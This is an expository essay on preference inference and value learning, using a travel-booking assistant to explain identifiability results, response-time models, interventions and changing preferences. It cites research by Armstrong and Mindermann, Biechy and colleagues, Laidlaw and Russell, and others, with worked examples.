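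Economists usually fill the gap with an assumption, such as setting one of the costs to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm that decides when to enter and leave a market to show how this can go wrong. The firm pays to enter, has fixed running costs, and recovers a scrap value when it leaves. If the economist sets the fixed costs to zero, the estimated profits are too high. The estimated entry costs and scrap values must then also be too high for the model to match how often the firm enters and leaves. This model fits the firm's choices exactly as well as the true one. But when the researchers simulate a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, the model predicts too large an increase in entry and exit. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can make the model predict a change in the wrong direction.

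Some predictions are the same whichever payoffs the economist assumes. These include how people will respond when an option disappears, or when a known amount is added to or subtracted from a payoff. In the flight example, a $30 fee on connections lowers the value of the connection from −20 to −50 under both reward functions, so both predict the same response. Predictions about a percentage change generally do depend on the assumed payoffs. If an insurer paid half the cost of a night at the airport, the connection would be worth −10 to a traveller who minds the night and still −20 to one who minds booking it. The assumed payoffs also generally matter when the probabilities of later events change, or when the economist applies one group's payoffs to another group.

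Using data on US farmland, researchers compared two models that made different assumptions about the cost of switching land between uses. The models' predictions matched for farmers' long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but for a fertiliser tax they differed even in the direction of the response. Predicting what people will do is also not always enough to tell whether they will be better off, because welfare depends on payoffs that their behaviour may not determine.

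Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that more predictions are safe for one-off choices than for dynamic ones. This helps an assistant with a modest task, such as choosing a single flight from a list, which has few later consequences. When choices do not determine a single answer, an economist can still give a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies how much can be learned from choices in such cases.

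All these results treat the person's discount factor as known. If it isn't, choices also fail to separate impatience from preference, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes in reviewing the work of Magnac and Thesmar. In the earlier snack example, a person bought a sweet snack that would cause her 8 units of displeasure two hours later, because at the counter she gave that displeasure only a third of its full weight. A patient person who would suffer only 2.67 units would buy it just as readily. An assistant that sees only purchases at the counter cannot tell whether the buyer barely minds feeling sluggish or minds a lot but underrates it when buying.

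### When the way of choosing is unknown too

Impatience is one of many ways people may depart from what is best for them. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists and computer scientists have done little work on inferring the preferences of people who do not optimise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about such a person without assuming anything about how she chooses.

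They describe her with two components. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, her mistakes and her biases. Applying it to the reward function gives her *policy*, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = policy.

They then suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her longer or in new surroundings would add nothing. The observer must work backwards from the policy to the right pair of planner and reward function.

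Without further assumptions, a person's choices aren't enough to tell their preferences from their biases, because every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour. Three pairs of planner and reward function that always fit are easy to construct.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
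| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores rewards and does what she does | 0 for everything |

In the first pair, the traveller is perfectly rational, so every booking is exactly what she wanted, including the one she made by misreading the duration. In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational and hates every flight she has taken. In the third, she wants nothing. Any explanation can be reversed as in the second pair. If a realistic planner with reward function R fits her behaviour, so does the opposite planner with −R, which describes someone who wants to waste time and money and reliably fails to do so.

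An assistant that had to act on this basis could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, suppose an assistant must choose between two actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1. If it picks one outright, that action could be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy can reduce it further.

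Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the shortest possible. The opposite of the true pair needs only two changes of sign, so it is about as simple as the true pair.

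The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true pair of planner and reward function has the shortest description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not identify the true pair, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

The last step is the conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair contains information the policy lacks. The traveller's policy includes the fact that a discount label changes her choices as much as a $30 price cut would. The true pair must also specify how much of that $30 is a mistake, and do the same for every other regularity in her behaviour. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures and individuals, and can change with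 the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that nobody has found a simple rule for deriving preferences from behaviour, although people have looked for a very long time.

This is the least secure part of the argument, since psychologists might find a compact theory of human error, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. The pairs in the table are close to the shortest possible, so the true pair can't be much shorter. A prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit would still turn a ten-bit difference into odds of about a thousand to one. But the wrong pairs may not be the longer ones, because a program that looks for the lowest number is as short as one that looks for the highest.

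### Objections to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the impossibility result applies to people too, even though people infer one another's wants all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake.

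Research in cognitive science is consistent with this reply. Rawat and Rust describe models in which an observer works out what someone wants by reversing a model of how that person plans, for instance by assuming that people weigh rewards against costs. Such models can match human judgements, but they assume a model of planning from the start. The observers in the experiments of Evans and colleagues inferred that a walker had given in to doughnuts, but they also had to assume that people can give in to temptation. The objection shows that the necessary assumptions are available, but not that they are correct. People's agreement is also weaker evidence when they all start from the same assumptions.

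Another objection is that the argument is based only on behaviour and leaves out what goes on inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this using a poker example. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. She can fold, or she can call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, because of his confidence, that he does have them.

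If Alice were a computer program, its code could show which explanation is right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Internal structure is therefore evidence, and the theorem about policies does not rule out using it. But the code helps only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what the internal states mean. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would also help in practice, but the researchers note that interpreting those games already requires many assumptions about how people pursue what they want. An assistant that sees only a list of bookings has no evidence of internal structure.

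An assistant that tries to satisfy a person's preferences needs more than correct predictions of their behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, explains why by contrasting preferences with physics. A theory could say that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish it from general relativity, and an engineer would get the same results with either. Two theories of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but a machine trying to satisfy those preferences could act differently depending on which theory it used.

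A reader's comment below the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. If they want to drink it, a helpful machine will make the coffee. If they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it, the machine should help them cut down. In the comment's more disturbing example, a person who has never taken heroin would probably want it after trying it, so a machine could conclude that avoiding heroin is a mistake. That theory and the theory that the person is right to avoid heroin both predict their behaviour perfectly.

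An assistant that only saves the traveller effort, by booking what she would have booked, just has to predict her choices. It will choose the flight with the misleading discount label because she would have. To do better for her than she would have done herself, it must also know which of her choices are mistakes. Many people would want this from an assistant, so the objection that prediction is enough holds only for a limited kind of help.

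Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few weak assumptions about planners and rewards, combined with enough data, will determine the rest. Earlier methods in this field already work this way. Boltzmann choice, for example, assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, which rules out the anti-rational traveller. If the assistant also assumes that a "was $320" label is worth nothing in itself, the $30 counts as a bias. The assistant can then use the bookings to measure that bias, but not to justify the assumption.

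### A bias that choices cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows for arbitrarily strange planners, but Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that the problem remains for an ordinary person with one simple bias. They study someone who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from how each one turns out.

Suppose the traveller flies with two airlines. With the first, 80% of trips go well, and with the second, 30%. Her impressions are unreliable in a fixed way. She registers a good trip as good with probability u = 0.9 and a bad trip as good with probability v = 0.2. An airline whose true success rate is μ therefore appears to her to succeed at the rate

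ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ).

This gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the first airline and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41 for the second.

A second traveller has accurate impressions and flies with airlines whose true success rates are 0.76 and 0.41. Both travellers start with the same beliefs and choose by *Thompson sampling*. Before every trip, they each draw one success rate per airline from their current beliefs and book the airline with the higher draw.

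Theorem 4.3 of the paper states that the two travellers produce every possible sequence of bookings, of any length, with the same probability. The proof goes one trip at a time. Before the first trip their beliefs are identical, so one is as likely as the other to choose any given airline. If they choose the same airline, they are equally likely to come away with a good impression. They revise their beliefs in the same way after the same impression, so their next choices again have the same probabilities, and so on for later trips.

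An assistant that sees only the bookings cannot tell which traveller it is serving. If it starts with a probability of one half that she is biased, that probability will still be one half after a thousand trips. Any rule for labelling travellers as biased or unbiased has two error rates that add up to one, so at least one is 50% or more. The assistant also cannot learn how severe a bias is. A traveller with u = 0.8 and v = 0.1 would make the same bookings with airlines whose true success rates are about 0.94 and 0.44.

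Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem by simulation. They generated 10,000 sequences of choices from biased users and 10,000 from matching unbiased ones, each up to 800 choices long, and trained two kinds of classifier to tell them apart. Both classifiers, and an approximation of the best possible rule, were right 50.0% of the time, within 0.3 percentage points. In six further settings, with two to six options and various values of u and v, the trained classifier's accuracy ranged from 49.5% to 50.3%. An observer that also saw how the choices turned out learned which users were biased. These results confirm the calculation but add no evidence about real people, since the theorem already implies that the classifiers must fail.

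The equivalence depends on the assistant not knowing the true success rates. If it knew that 80% and 30% of the two airlines' trips go well, it could in principle notice that the traveller was learning as if the rates were 76% and 41%. Calling her impressions biased is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If a good trip is one that gets her to a meeting on time, the airline's records are a better guide than her impression. But her impression may be what counts if a good trip is one she enjoys, and in that case the first airline's true rate is 76%.

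Failing to detect the bias need not stop the assistant from finding the better airline. The difference between the two apparent success rates is

ν₁ − ν₂ = (u − v) × (μ₁ − μ₂).

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Whenever u is greater than v, the better airline also appears better, and a traveller who keeps learning will come to favour it. Because of the bias, she needs more than twice as many trips to tell the airlines apart with the same confidence. But an assistant that recommends the airline she eventually settles on will be right without knowing whether she is biased.

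If v is greater than u, the worse airline appears better. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the airlines appear to succeed at rates of 0.40 and 0.65, so she settles on the worse one. Biechy and colleagues included these values of u and v in their tests, and the classifier again scored 50.0%. This case is probably rare, because few people would register bad trips as good more often than good ones. A bias that favours one option is more likely. If the traveller is loyal to the second airline and excuses most of its failures, v might be 0.8 for that airline only. It then appears to succeed at a rate of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.83, ahead of the first airline's 0.76. The same proof applies, because an unbiased traveller facing rates of 0.76 and 0.83 would behave identically. An assistant that relies on her bookings will keep recommending an airline that fails 70% of the time.

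The theorem covers only distortions that stay fixed. In confirmation bias, the more people believe in an option, the more they discount its bad outcomes. Biechy and colleagues prove that this can leave a person permanently stuck on a worse option. In their simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. The researchers also prove that deliberate interventions can expose this bias, but it is an open question whether an observer could detect it from choices alone.

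## What further evidence makes identification possible

Bookings alone cannot show whether the $30 pull of a discount label comes from a mistake or from the traveller's enjoyment of a bargain. An assistant can learn more from how she books for someone else, how long she hesitates, or what she says about her choice. This evidence helps only if the assistant assumes something about how it relates to her preferences, and collecting some of it takes her time or money or reduces her trust.

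### Tasks with a known goal

Suppose the traveller books trips for a colleague who values an hour at $40 and doesn't care about discounts. If she chooses as though a label were worth $30, that is an error, because the assistant knows what she was trying to achieve. If she makes the same error in her own bookings, the assistant can subtract it. It can then infer from her choices between flights an hour apart that she values her time at $40 an hour, rather than the $10 it seemed to be before. If β is known, the assistant could measure the label's effect with a standard error of $10 from about 16 bookings for the colleague.

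The weak point is the assumption that she chooses the same way when booking for herself and for a colleague. If the label affects only her own bookings, the assistant will conclude that she enjoys bargains, although she may just be more careful with a colleague's money.

Ghosal and colleagues used assigned goals to estimate a single number, β. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner. They used a neural network as the planner to avoid having to name the bias in advance. Their simulated people walked around random grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind came with and without Boltzmann noise, for 12 versions in all.

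The researchers tried two ways around Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then worked backwards through it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they assumed that people are close to rational. They trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted it and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the observed behaviour. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in every grid.

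The table shows the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 kinds of person.

| Treatment of the person's planner | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed to follow Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from rationality | 86% |
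| Learned from scratch | 3% |

The network that learned from scratch predicted behaviour best, but it learned almost nothing about what people wanted. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the actions of perfectly rational walkers, compared with 64% for the network that started from rationality.

Learning the planner also introduced error, because a neural network plans only approximately. For perfectly rational walkers, an exact calculation earned 98% of the best possible reward, and the learned planners earned about 87%. The exact calculation also did better for hyperbolic discounters without noise, earning at least 96%, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. With Boltzmann noise, however, it earned only 9% for otherwise rational walkers. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the gain from flexibility, and recommended a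 middle ground between learning biases and specifying them. They also caution that all their people were simulated and that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. An assistant with a few sessions has far fewer than 8,000 observations, so it could use this method to measure a bias it already suspects, but could hardly discover an unknown one.

### Changed circumstances

A storm that raises the risk of missing a connection from 10% to 50% would distinguish the traveller who dreads a night at the airport from the one who dislikes booking connections. At β = 0.05, the first books the connection 12% of the time, and the second still books it 88% of the time. A single booking in the storm therefore shifts the odds toward the second explanation by a factor of 7.4.

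Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this for people who plan ahead and choose with Boltzmann noise. Seeing the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment determines the rewards up to a constant. In the economists' example, where three numbers had to determine six payoffs, the second environment supplies three more numbers. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether the environments differ enough.

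An observer who can design the environments needs few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to learn as much about the reward function as is theoretically possible. An assistant can vary the flights it lists, but it can't control the weather. When the weather supplies the variation, the assistant gets evidence without burdening the traveller. It must still assume that she knows about the new risk and that neither her preferences nor her way of choosing has changed. However many environments it observes, it also needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

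Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found that choices with uncertain outcomes are often the most revealing. Suppose the direct flight costs $60 more and a missed connection costs the traveller L dollars. If she minimises her expected cost, she flies direct when the risk of missing the connection is above 60 / L. If an assistant sees her accept a 25% risk and refuse a 35% risk, it can infer that L is between $171 and $240. If every connection were certain to work or certain to fail, any L above $60 would predict the same bookings. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can locate the threshold in that case, however many decisions it observes.

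With uncertainty, they show that the following number of decisions is enough to estimate the threshold to within ε, except with probability δ:

ln(2 / δ) / (p × ε).

Here p measures how often the person faces risks close to the threshold. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 37 bookings are enough to locate the threshold to within ten percentage points with 95% probability. If risks near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 369. Most real connections are fairly safe, so the larger number is probably more realistic for a traveller whose threshold is 30%.

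Laidlaw and Russell also allow for one kind of systematic error, ignoring some of the available information. A doctor in a busy emergency room might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a possible heart attack. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is enough. If not, the observer can still recover how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment, given a technical condition on the possible decision rules. Halving the error in that estimate then takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

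This improves on treating every error as noise, but it depends on knowing the true probabilities and on the doctor making the best use of the information they consider. It would not help with the traveller who mistakes a 5% risk of missing a connection for a 30% risk.

### How long a choice takes

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and to hesitate when two are close. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains this by treating a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence:

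evidence after time t = v × t + random fluctuation.

The drift v is the difference in utility between two options. The person chooses one option when the evidence reaches a and the other when it falls to −a, so a larger a means a more cautious person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

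average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The choice formula is Boltzmann choice with β = 2a, so the model keeps the choice model used so far and adds a prediction about time. The table assumes a = 1 and a time unit of ten seconds.

| Utility difference | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 seconds |
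| 0.5 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 2 | 98.2% | 4.8 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds |

When the utility difference rises from 2 to 4, her choices hardly change, going from one mistake in 56 to one in 3,000, but her average response time almost halves. Response times therefore add most when preferences are strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices are nearly all the same, but a slow skip suggests that the customer was tempted. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times helped a system find a person's best option with fewer errors in the same total time.

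Decision times can also help distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing, since both can produce the same choices. Someone with a utility difference of 1 and a caution of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does someone with a difference of 0.5 and a caution of 2. But the first person takes 7.6 seconds on average and the second takes 30. Echenique and colleagues use decision times to estimate a population's average preference, assuming that everyone is equally cautious. Comparing two individuals requires a different assumption, that the random fluctuation is equally large in both, because a slow reader could otherwise be mistaken for someone with a weak preference.

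Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, asked whether a transformer can adapt to a new kind of person from examples in its prompt, without retraining. They proved that a simple transformer can fail when the examples show only people's choices, even with unlimited examples, but succeeds when they also include response times.

The proof concerns a one-layer network that averages the person's choices, weighted by how the options differed, and then applies a fixed linear rule. If the options always differ by one unit of a single feature, the averages for people whose weights on that feature are 1, 2 and 4 are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A linear rule that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns the others into 1.6 and 2.1 instead of 2 and 4, so it underestimates strong preferences. Dividing the average choice by the average decision time corrects this, because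 under the drift-diffusion model the ratio is proportional to the utility difference.

In simulations, the researchers also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With choices alone, its accuracy was 92.5% for familiar kinds of people and 69.4% for a new kind. Adding times lowered its accuracy for familiar kinds to 90.5% but raised it for the new kind to 87.5%. The researchers then used data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. After 16 examples from people it had not trained on, GPT-2 predicted 63.1% of choices without times and 70.5% with them.

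Ordinary logistic regression can recover a new person's weights from choices alone, up to a common scale, and so can the Bayesian calculation in the flight examples. Sun and colleagues' claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible is therefore too strong, since the obstacle is the fixed linear rule. Their theory also averages response times over many people with identical preferences, while an assistant has one person and usually one response time per question.

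Recording response times requires no effort from the user, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that time stamps exist even in experiments that were not designed to measure response times. But a long pause may mean that the traveller answered the phone. People also get faster with practice, and *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) notes that the basic model cannot account for changes in speed or caution as they learn. An assistant could mistake the traveller's growing familiarity with the booking page for stronger preferences.

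Response times also do not reveal a bias that makes an option look better. If a label adds $30 to a flight's apparent value, it changes the drift exactly as a $30 price cut would, so her choices and response times are the same whether the label misleads her or gives her $30 worth of real enjoyment.

### Deliberate interventions

An assistant can also change what the person experiences and watch how she responds. Biechy and colleagues use this to reveal confirmation bias. In their model, the user always registers good outcomes correctly. If her estimate of an option's success rate is m, she registers a failure as a failure with probability at most

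C × (1 − m)^p,

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a traveller who expects 80% of an airline's trips to go well notices at most 4% of the bad ones. At 90%, she notices at most 1%.

Each failure that she takes for a success makes her more confident and less likely to notice the next one. Her chances of noticing shrink so fast that their sum over infinitely many trips is finite, so she may never notice a failure. Her chance of trying another airline shrinks in a similar way if she initially thinks the others are unlikely to be excellent. She therefore has a positive probability of staying with a worse airline forever. In one simulation, users began with a good opinion of an option that succeeded half the time, while the best option succeeded 80% of the time. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became stuck on the worse option.

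The test uses this persistence as evidence. The observer makes the trusted option fail many times in a row, then checks what the user chooses next. Suppose a user's past experience amounts to five successes and one failure. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate of the success rate falls from 83% to 23%, and she will probably leave. A user who mistakes all 16 for successes now estimates it at 95% and will probably stay. By Theorem 5.2, if the user is confident enough at the start, the observer can make the test's error as small as desired with a finite number of failures.

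The theorem guaranteed that 260 rounds would be enough for a target equivalent to 95% accuracy in the simulations. Simulated users were distinguishable after 16 rounds when the observer forced them to keep choosing the option. A gentler version, in which the option failed only when users chose it themselves, took 27 rounds and caused an average of 9.6 failures for an unbiased user, compared with 16.1 in the forced version.

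These users were extremely biased. With the settings behind those figures, C = 0.01 and p = 2, a user who expects an 83% success rate notices one failure in 3,600. The guarantee covers only users who initially notice at most about one failure in 390. The test worked far beyond that range, but when users initially noticed about 11% of failures, the gentler version did not reach the target within 600 rounds, while the forced version reached it in 24. Milder biases, which are presumably more common, are therefore harder to detect.

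The test can also fail for a memoryless bias, in which the chance of misreading an outcome does not depend on what the person already believes. Suppose a traveller registers 90% of good trips as good and always recognises a bad one. She and an unbiased traveller both recognise a forced failure, so they react in the same way and the observer learns nothing. If she mistakes some bad trips for good ones, forced failures affect the two differently, but the theorem gives no number of rounds for that case.

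The researchers do not recommend using the test as it stands. They write that even 16 consecutive failures would cause severe frustration, loss of trust or abandonment, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They call for consent, low stakes and counter-evidence the user can verify. A user who stays with an option may be right about it. Finding a bias does not correct it or make the user better off.

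The assistant could study the discount label honestly and at much lower cost by hiding the labels on a random half of its lists, with the traveller's agreement. If the slow flight is $15 cheaper and takes an hour longer, 50 choices with labels and 50 without would give an estimate of the label's effect with a standard error of about $9, assuming β = 0.05. This would separate the label's effect from the value of her time even if every slow flight normally has a label. But she would have to make 100 choices, and the result would show the size of the effect, not whether she would want the assistant to remove it.

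### Changing how people answer

An assistant can also try to make the person's answers fit its choice model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026) by having people compare short paths of a vehicle on a grid. In their simplest illustration, each move costs 1 point, a coin gives 1 and the destination gives 50. One choice model, *partial return*, adds up the points from the part of the path shown. Another, *regret*, measures how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Partial return can favor a path that collects coins but wastes time, even when regret favors one that heads straight for the destination.

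The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and then tried three ways of changing how people answered.

| Intervention | Effect on answers |
|---|---|
| Displaying each path's partial return or regret | Answers moved significantly towards the displayed measure in both cases |
| Training people to calculate the measure | Answers moved significantly towards it in both cases |
| Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | A small but significant move towards partial return |
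| Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | No significant move towards regret |

Displaying the measure helped the system recover the scoring rules from fewer answers, but an assistant could not do this in practice because it would already need to know the person's reward function. Training helped with regret but not with partial return. When people trained on one game and then answered questions about another, the training moved their answers towards partial return but not towards regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the participants. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third way of comparing paths significantly moved people towards regret instead. The training and wording conditions had only nine or ten people each, so these results are suggestive.

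Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiment cannot show whether this would hold in other settings, because the participants were pursuing points that the researchers had assigned. The participants' untrained answers were closer to regret than the trained group's answers were to partial return in the new game. Training people in partial return therefore taught them a way of judging that did not come naturally.

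It matters a lot whether the interface gives the traveller a method for choosing or a value to apply. Showing the total travel time next to each price helps her apply whatever value she puts on an hour. Teaching her to accept any flight that saves time for less than $30 an hour would make her choices very consistent, but the assistant would then learn the $30 it had taught her. Asking her to imagine that both fares are full price is closer to giving her a method, although it assumes that a discount should not count. One check is to remove the prompts later and see whether her choices still fit the estimate. She should also be able to reject the method.

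### Reasons people give

The traveller may explain her choices. If she says she took the $200 flight because it left at ten in the morning, the assistant learns about a feature it may not have been tracking. She can also say that she wishes discount labels did not sway her, which bears directly on whether the $30 is a mistake. The assistant cannot get that judgement from any number of bookings, response times or hidden labels.

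Her explanation can still be wrong, because she may not have noticed the label's effect or may prefer a reason that sounds sensible. People also adapt their answers to what they think the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people labelling data for an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system particular norms. They argue that such feedback is better understood as a survey response than as an observation of a stable preference. Laidlaw and Russell raise the concern that people may find comparisons hard to evaluate in the abstract, so their answers can differ from what they do in real decisions.

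The assistant should therefore treat a stated reason as another observation with its own likelihood. Suppose it thinks the departure time and the discount label are equally likely to have caused the booking. She would mention the departure time with probability 0.8 if it was the cause, and with probability 0.4 if the label was, because few people attribute a choice to a label. If she mentions the departure time, the probability that it was the cause rises from 0.5 to 0.67. An assistant that took her at her word would raise it to 1 and stop looking for the label's effect.

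These probabilities are assumptions too, but the assistant can test the explanation. It can offer her two flights at similar prices, an unlabeled one leaving at ten and a labeled one leaving at six. If she keeps choosing the early flight, the departure time was probably not the main reason. The assistant can then show her the pattern and ask whether she wants it to ignore the labels when it recommends flights.

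## When the person's preferences change, and when the system changes them

In her first session, the traveller paid $310 for a three-and-a-half-hour flight when a six-hour flight cost $240. Suppose the assistant offers her the same flights at the same prices three months later, and she takes the slower one. Bayes' rule combines the two choices into one intermediate estimate of her preferences. That is correct if her preferences stayed the same, but they may have changed, and the assistant may have helped to change them.

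### Four reasons for a different answer

She may have made a mistake. If an hour is worth $40 to her and β is 0.05 per dollar, she picks the faster flight 82% of the time, so her answers on two occasions will differ 30% of the time even if nothing has changed. Or the trip may be different, because this time nobody is waiting for her. She may also have been guessing in the first session, because she had never taken such a slow flight and didn't know how little it would bother her. Or her preferences may have changed, perhaps because she has come to enjoy reading on planes.

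A person's learning is easy to confuse with a change in her preference. If she was still learning when she first answered, that answer was a poor guide even then, whereas if her preference has changed, the answer was right at the time and is now out of date.

| Reason | What happens next | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Her usual answer soon returns | Weigh all her answers equally |
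| New context | Her old answer returns with the old kind of trip | Revise the estimate for this trip and barely change the lasting one |
| Still learning | Her answers settle as she gains experience | Trust later answers more, and help her try things |
| Changed preference | Her new answer persists on every kind of trip | Give older answers less weight |

The assistant can check whether noise explains her differing answers by repeating a question both within a session and between sessions. Suppose an hour is now worth only $10 to her. Two answers within a session will differ at most 30% of the time, but an answer from before the change and one from after it will differ 76% of the time. If she contradicts herself much more between sessions than within them, noise alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because a new context, learning or a changed preference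 could each have lowered the value of an hour.

### Repeated questions about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions in this way. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 choices. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so that participants would not remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

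On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. A person with fixed preferences who picks the better option 80% to 94% of the time would produce about the same figures, so these rates alone are not evidence of changing preferences.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They compared the 147 participants who were stable by both measures with the 153 who were unstable by both. Neural networks trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group.

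Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer one time in five, even a perfect model of their preferences will be wrong that often. But in three out of four tests, the unstable group's errors also increased with the number of questions since training, which constant noise would not cause.

The choices did not show why people had changed. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were tired and looking for a shortcut, an assistant should prefer their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should prefer the later ones. Participants who kept using many features may not have formed clear preferences yet, or they may have been weighing each case with care, and these explanations also call for different updates.

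Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend matching the remedy to the cause, and asking people for their reasons to identify it. Recent choices deserve more weight after a genuine change of mind, while methods that tolerate noise suit careless answers. The study did not test whether asking for reasons would distinguish the two. It also followed laypeople's judgements about hypothetical patients for only days, and larger changes may take months.

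### Letting old evidence fade

The usual remedy for a changed preference is to give older answers less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for language models trained on comparisons that people made at different times. They point out that methods which ignore change treat it as noise and count outdated answers as much as fresh ones. Their method chooses the preference parameters that maximise

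Σ γ^age × log P(answer | θ),

where age is the number of time steps since the answer, starting at zero for the latest, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the Bayesian calculation, this means raising each likelihood to the power γ^age. If an answer once multiplied the odds by 7.4 and its weight has since dropped to one half, it now multiplies them by 2.7.

With γ = 0.9 and one answer per step, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. They add up to 10, so the estimate rests on the equivalent of about ten answers, however many the person has given. A smaller γ lets the estimate follow a change sooner but makes it less precise, because it rests on fewer answers. The table shows this for the value of an hour. It assumes that each answer is as informative as a direct reading with a standard deviation of $20, as answers to the well-chosen questions in the earlier example were.

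| γ | Answers that count | Answers needed to cover 90% of a sudden change | Typical error if nothing changes | Typical error if the value drifts by about $2 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | $6.70 | $7.20 |
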